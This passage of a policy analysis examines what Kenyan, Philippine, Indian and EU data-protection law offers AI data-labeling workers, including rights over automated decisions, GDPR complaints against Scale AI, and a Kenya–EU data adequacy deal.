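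Workers might still learn part of the instructions by comparing scores. Suppose 100 raters each obtain 50 of their marked answers. If software nearly always marked "hateful" as wrong for messages that insulted migrants, a union could infer from the 5,000 results that the buyer's definition leaves migrants out. The raters would need the messages as well as the marks, and a company could withhold the messages to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy. Pooling the answers could also breach the confidentiality agreements. Tighanimine and colleagues had a sociologist analyze each worker's file separately and anonymize it before the group saw any comparison, which would reduce that risk but not remove it.

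Raters can also use laws on automated decisions. In Kenya, a company must tell a person in writing when software alone has made a decision that significantly affects her, and she can ask for a new decision that involves a human. This right resembles the review in Convention No. 193, but it is already law and applies whether or not the rater is an employee. The law also covers foreign platforms that process data about people in Kenya.

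According to *Philippines AI Note* (Tupaz, 2026), companies in the Philippines that make automated decisions about people must describe the "methods and logic" when they register with the privacy regulator. If the regulator applied this requirement to labeling platforms, it could learn how their scoring works without waiting for a worker to complain. India's Act will be less useful because it gives people access to data that they consented to share, while employers can often process staff records without consent.

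A regulator has the best chance of seeing the instructions. Under Kenya's Act, a firm that handles personal data for a client must have a written contract and follow the client's instructions. In the glasses case, the commissioner could demand both the contract and the instructions. Her staff would normally have to keep them confidential, so the public might learn her conclusions but not the wording.

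Raters on some platforms have weaker claims in Europe. On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in four EU countries on behalf of people who work on Outlier. The complaints concern advertising trackers, repeated face scans and data requests that Scale AI allegedly never answered (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Scale AI calls the claims unfounded, and no regulator has ruled. The GDPR can cover these workers because they are in the EU. Someone in Nairobi who uses the same platform lacks that basis for coverage, and Scale AI has no main office in Europe that could provide another.

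Access to data in Europe may also narrow. The EU's court recently held that companies may refuse requests as abusive only in exceptional cases, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*. The court added that a pattern of requests followed by compensation claims could be evidence of abuse. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR would let companies refuse requests that serve purposes other than data protection. A company could object on that ground when a union requests data as evidence for a pay dispute.

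### Stopping data compared with raising wages

Data law gives Kenya more power than wage law does over the labeling of data about people in Kenya. The Act applies to foreign companies that handle this data, and the commissioner can set conditions before it leaves the country. A developer that wants recordings of Kikuyu speakers in their own homes cannot move the recording work to Karur, India. Kenya could allow the recordings to be sent abroad on condition that workers can reject clips recorded without consent. This would protect the speakers, spare workers from labeling those clips and change what the model learns.

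Data protection law is a poor bargaining tool when the footage was recorded outside Kenya. If Kenya sets a wage floor, a buyer can stay and pay it, and the two sides can negotiate the amount. If a regulator halts the labeling, the workers immediately lose their income and the buyer can send the footage to India, where section 17 will exempt the local firm from asking about consent. Kenya would risk the jobs and might not improve privacy for anyone in the videos.

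A data commissioner's power is weakest over preference ratings, which matter most for alignment. If a model wrote both answers and the prompt isn't about a real person, the rating is personal data only because it identifies the rater. The platform can replace the rater's name with a number and keep the key, or it can delete the link so that the Act no longer covers the rating. A commissioner could therefore interrupt the training of an AI model for smart glasses more easily than the training of a chatbot.

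Kenya may gain more by becoming a place where companies can lawfully send data. In November it concluded talks with the EU on an agreement to let personal data move freely between the two, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). Msafiri, in *Kassait wins global privacy award*, writes that the agreement would be the first mutual arrangement of this kind with an African country. European buyers would no longer need special contract terms to send footage to Nairobi. If those terms cost them 10 cents per hour of labeling, Kenyan wages could rise by the same amount without making the work more expensive for buyers.

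The EU can withdraw such an arrangement if data protection proves inadequate. This gives Kenya a commercial reason to finish the glasses investigation and to raise its maximum fine, which is currently low enough for large companies to ignore.
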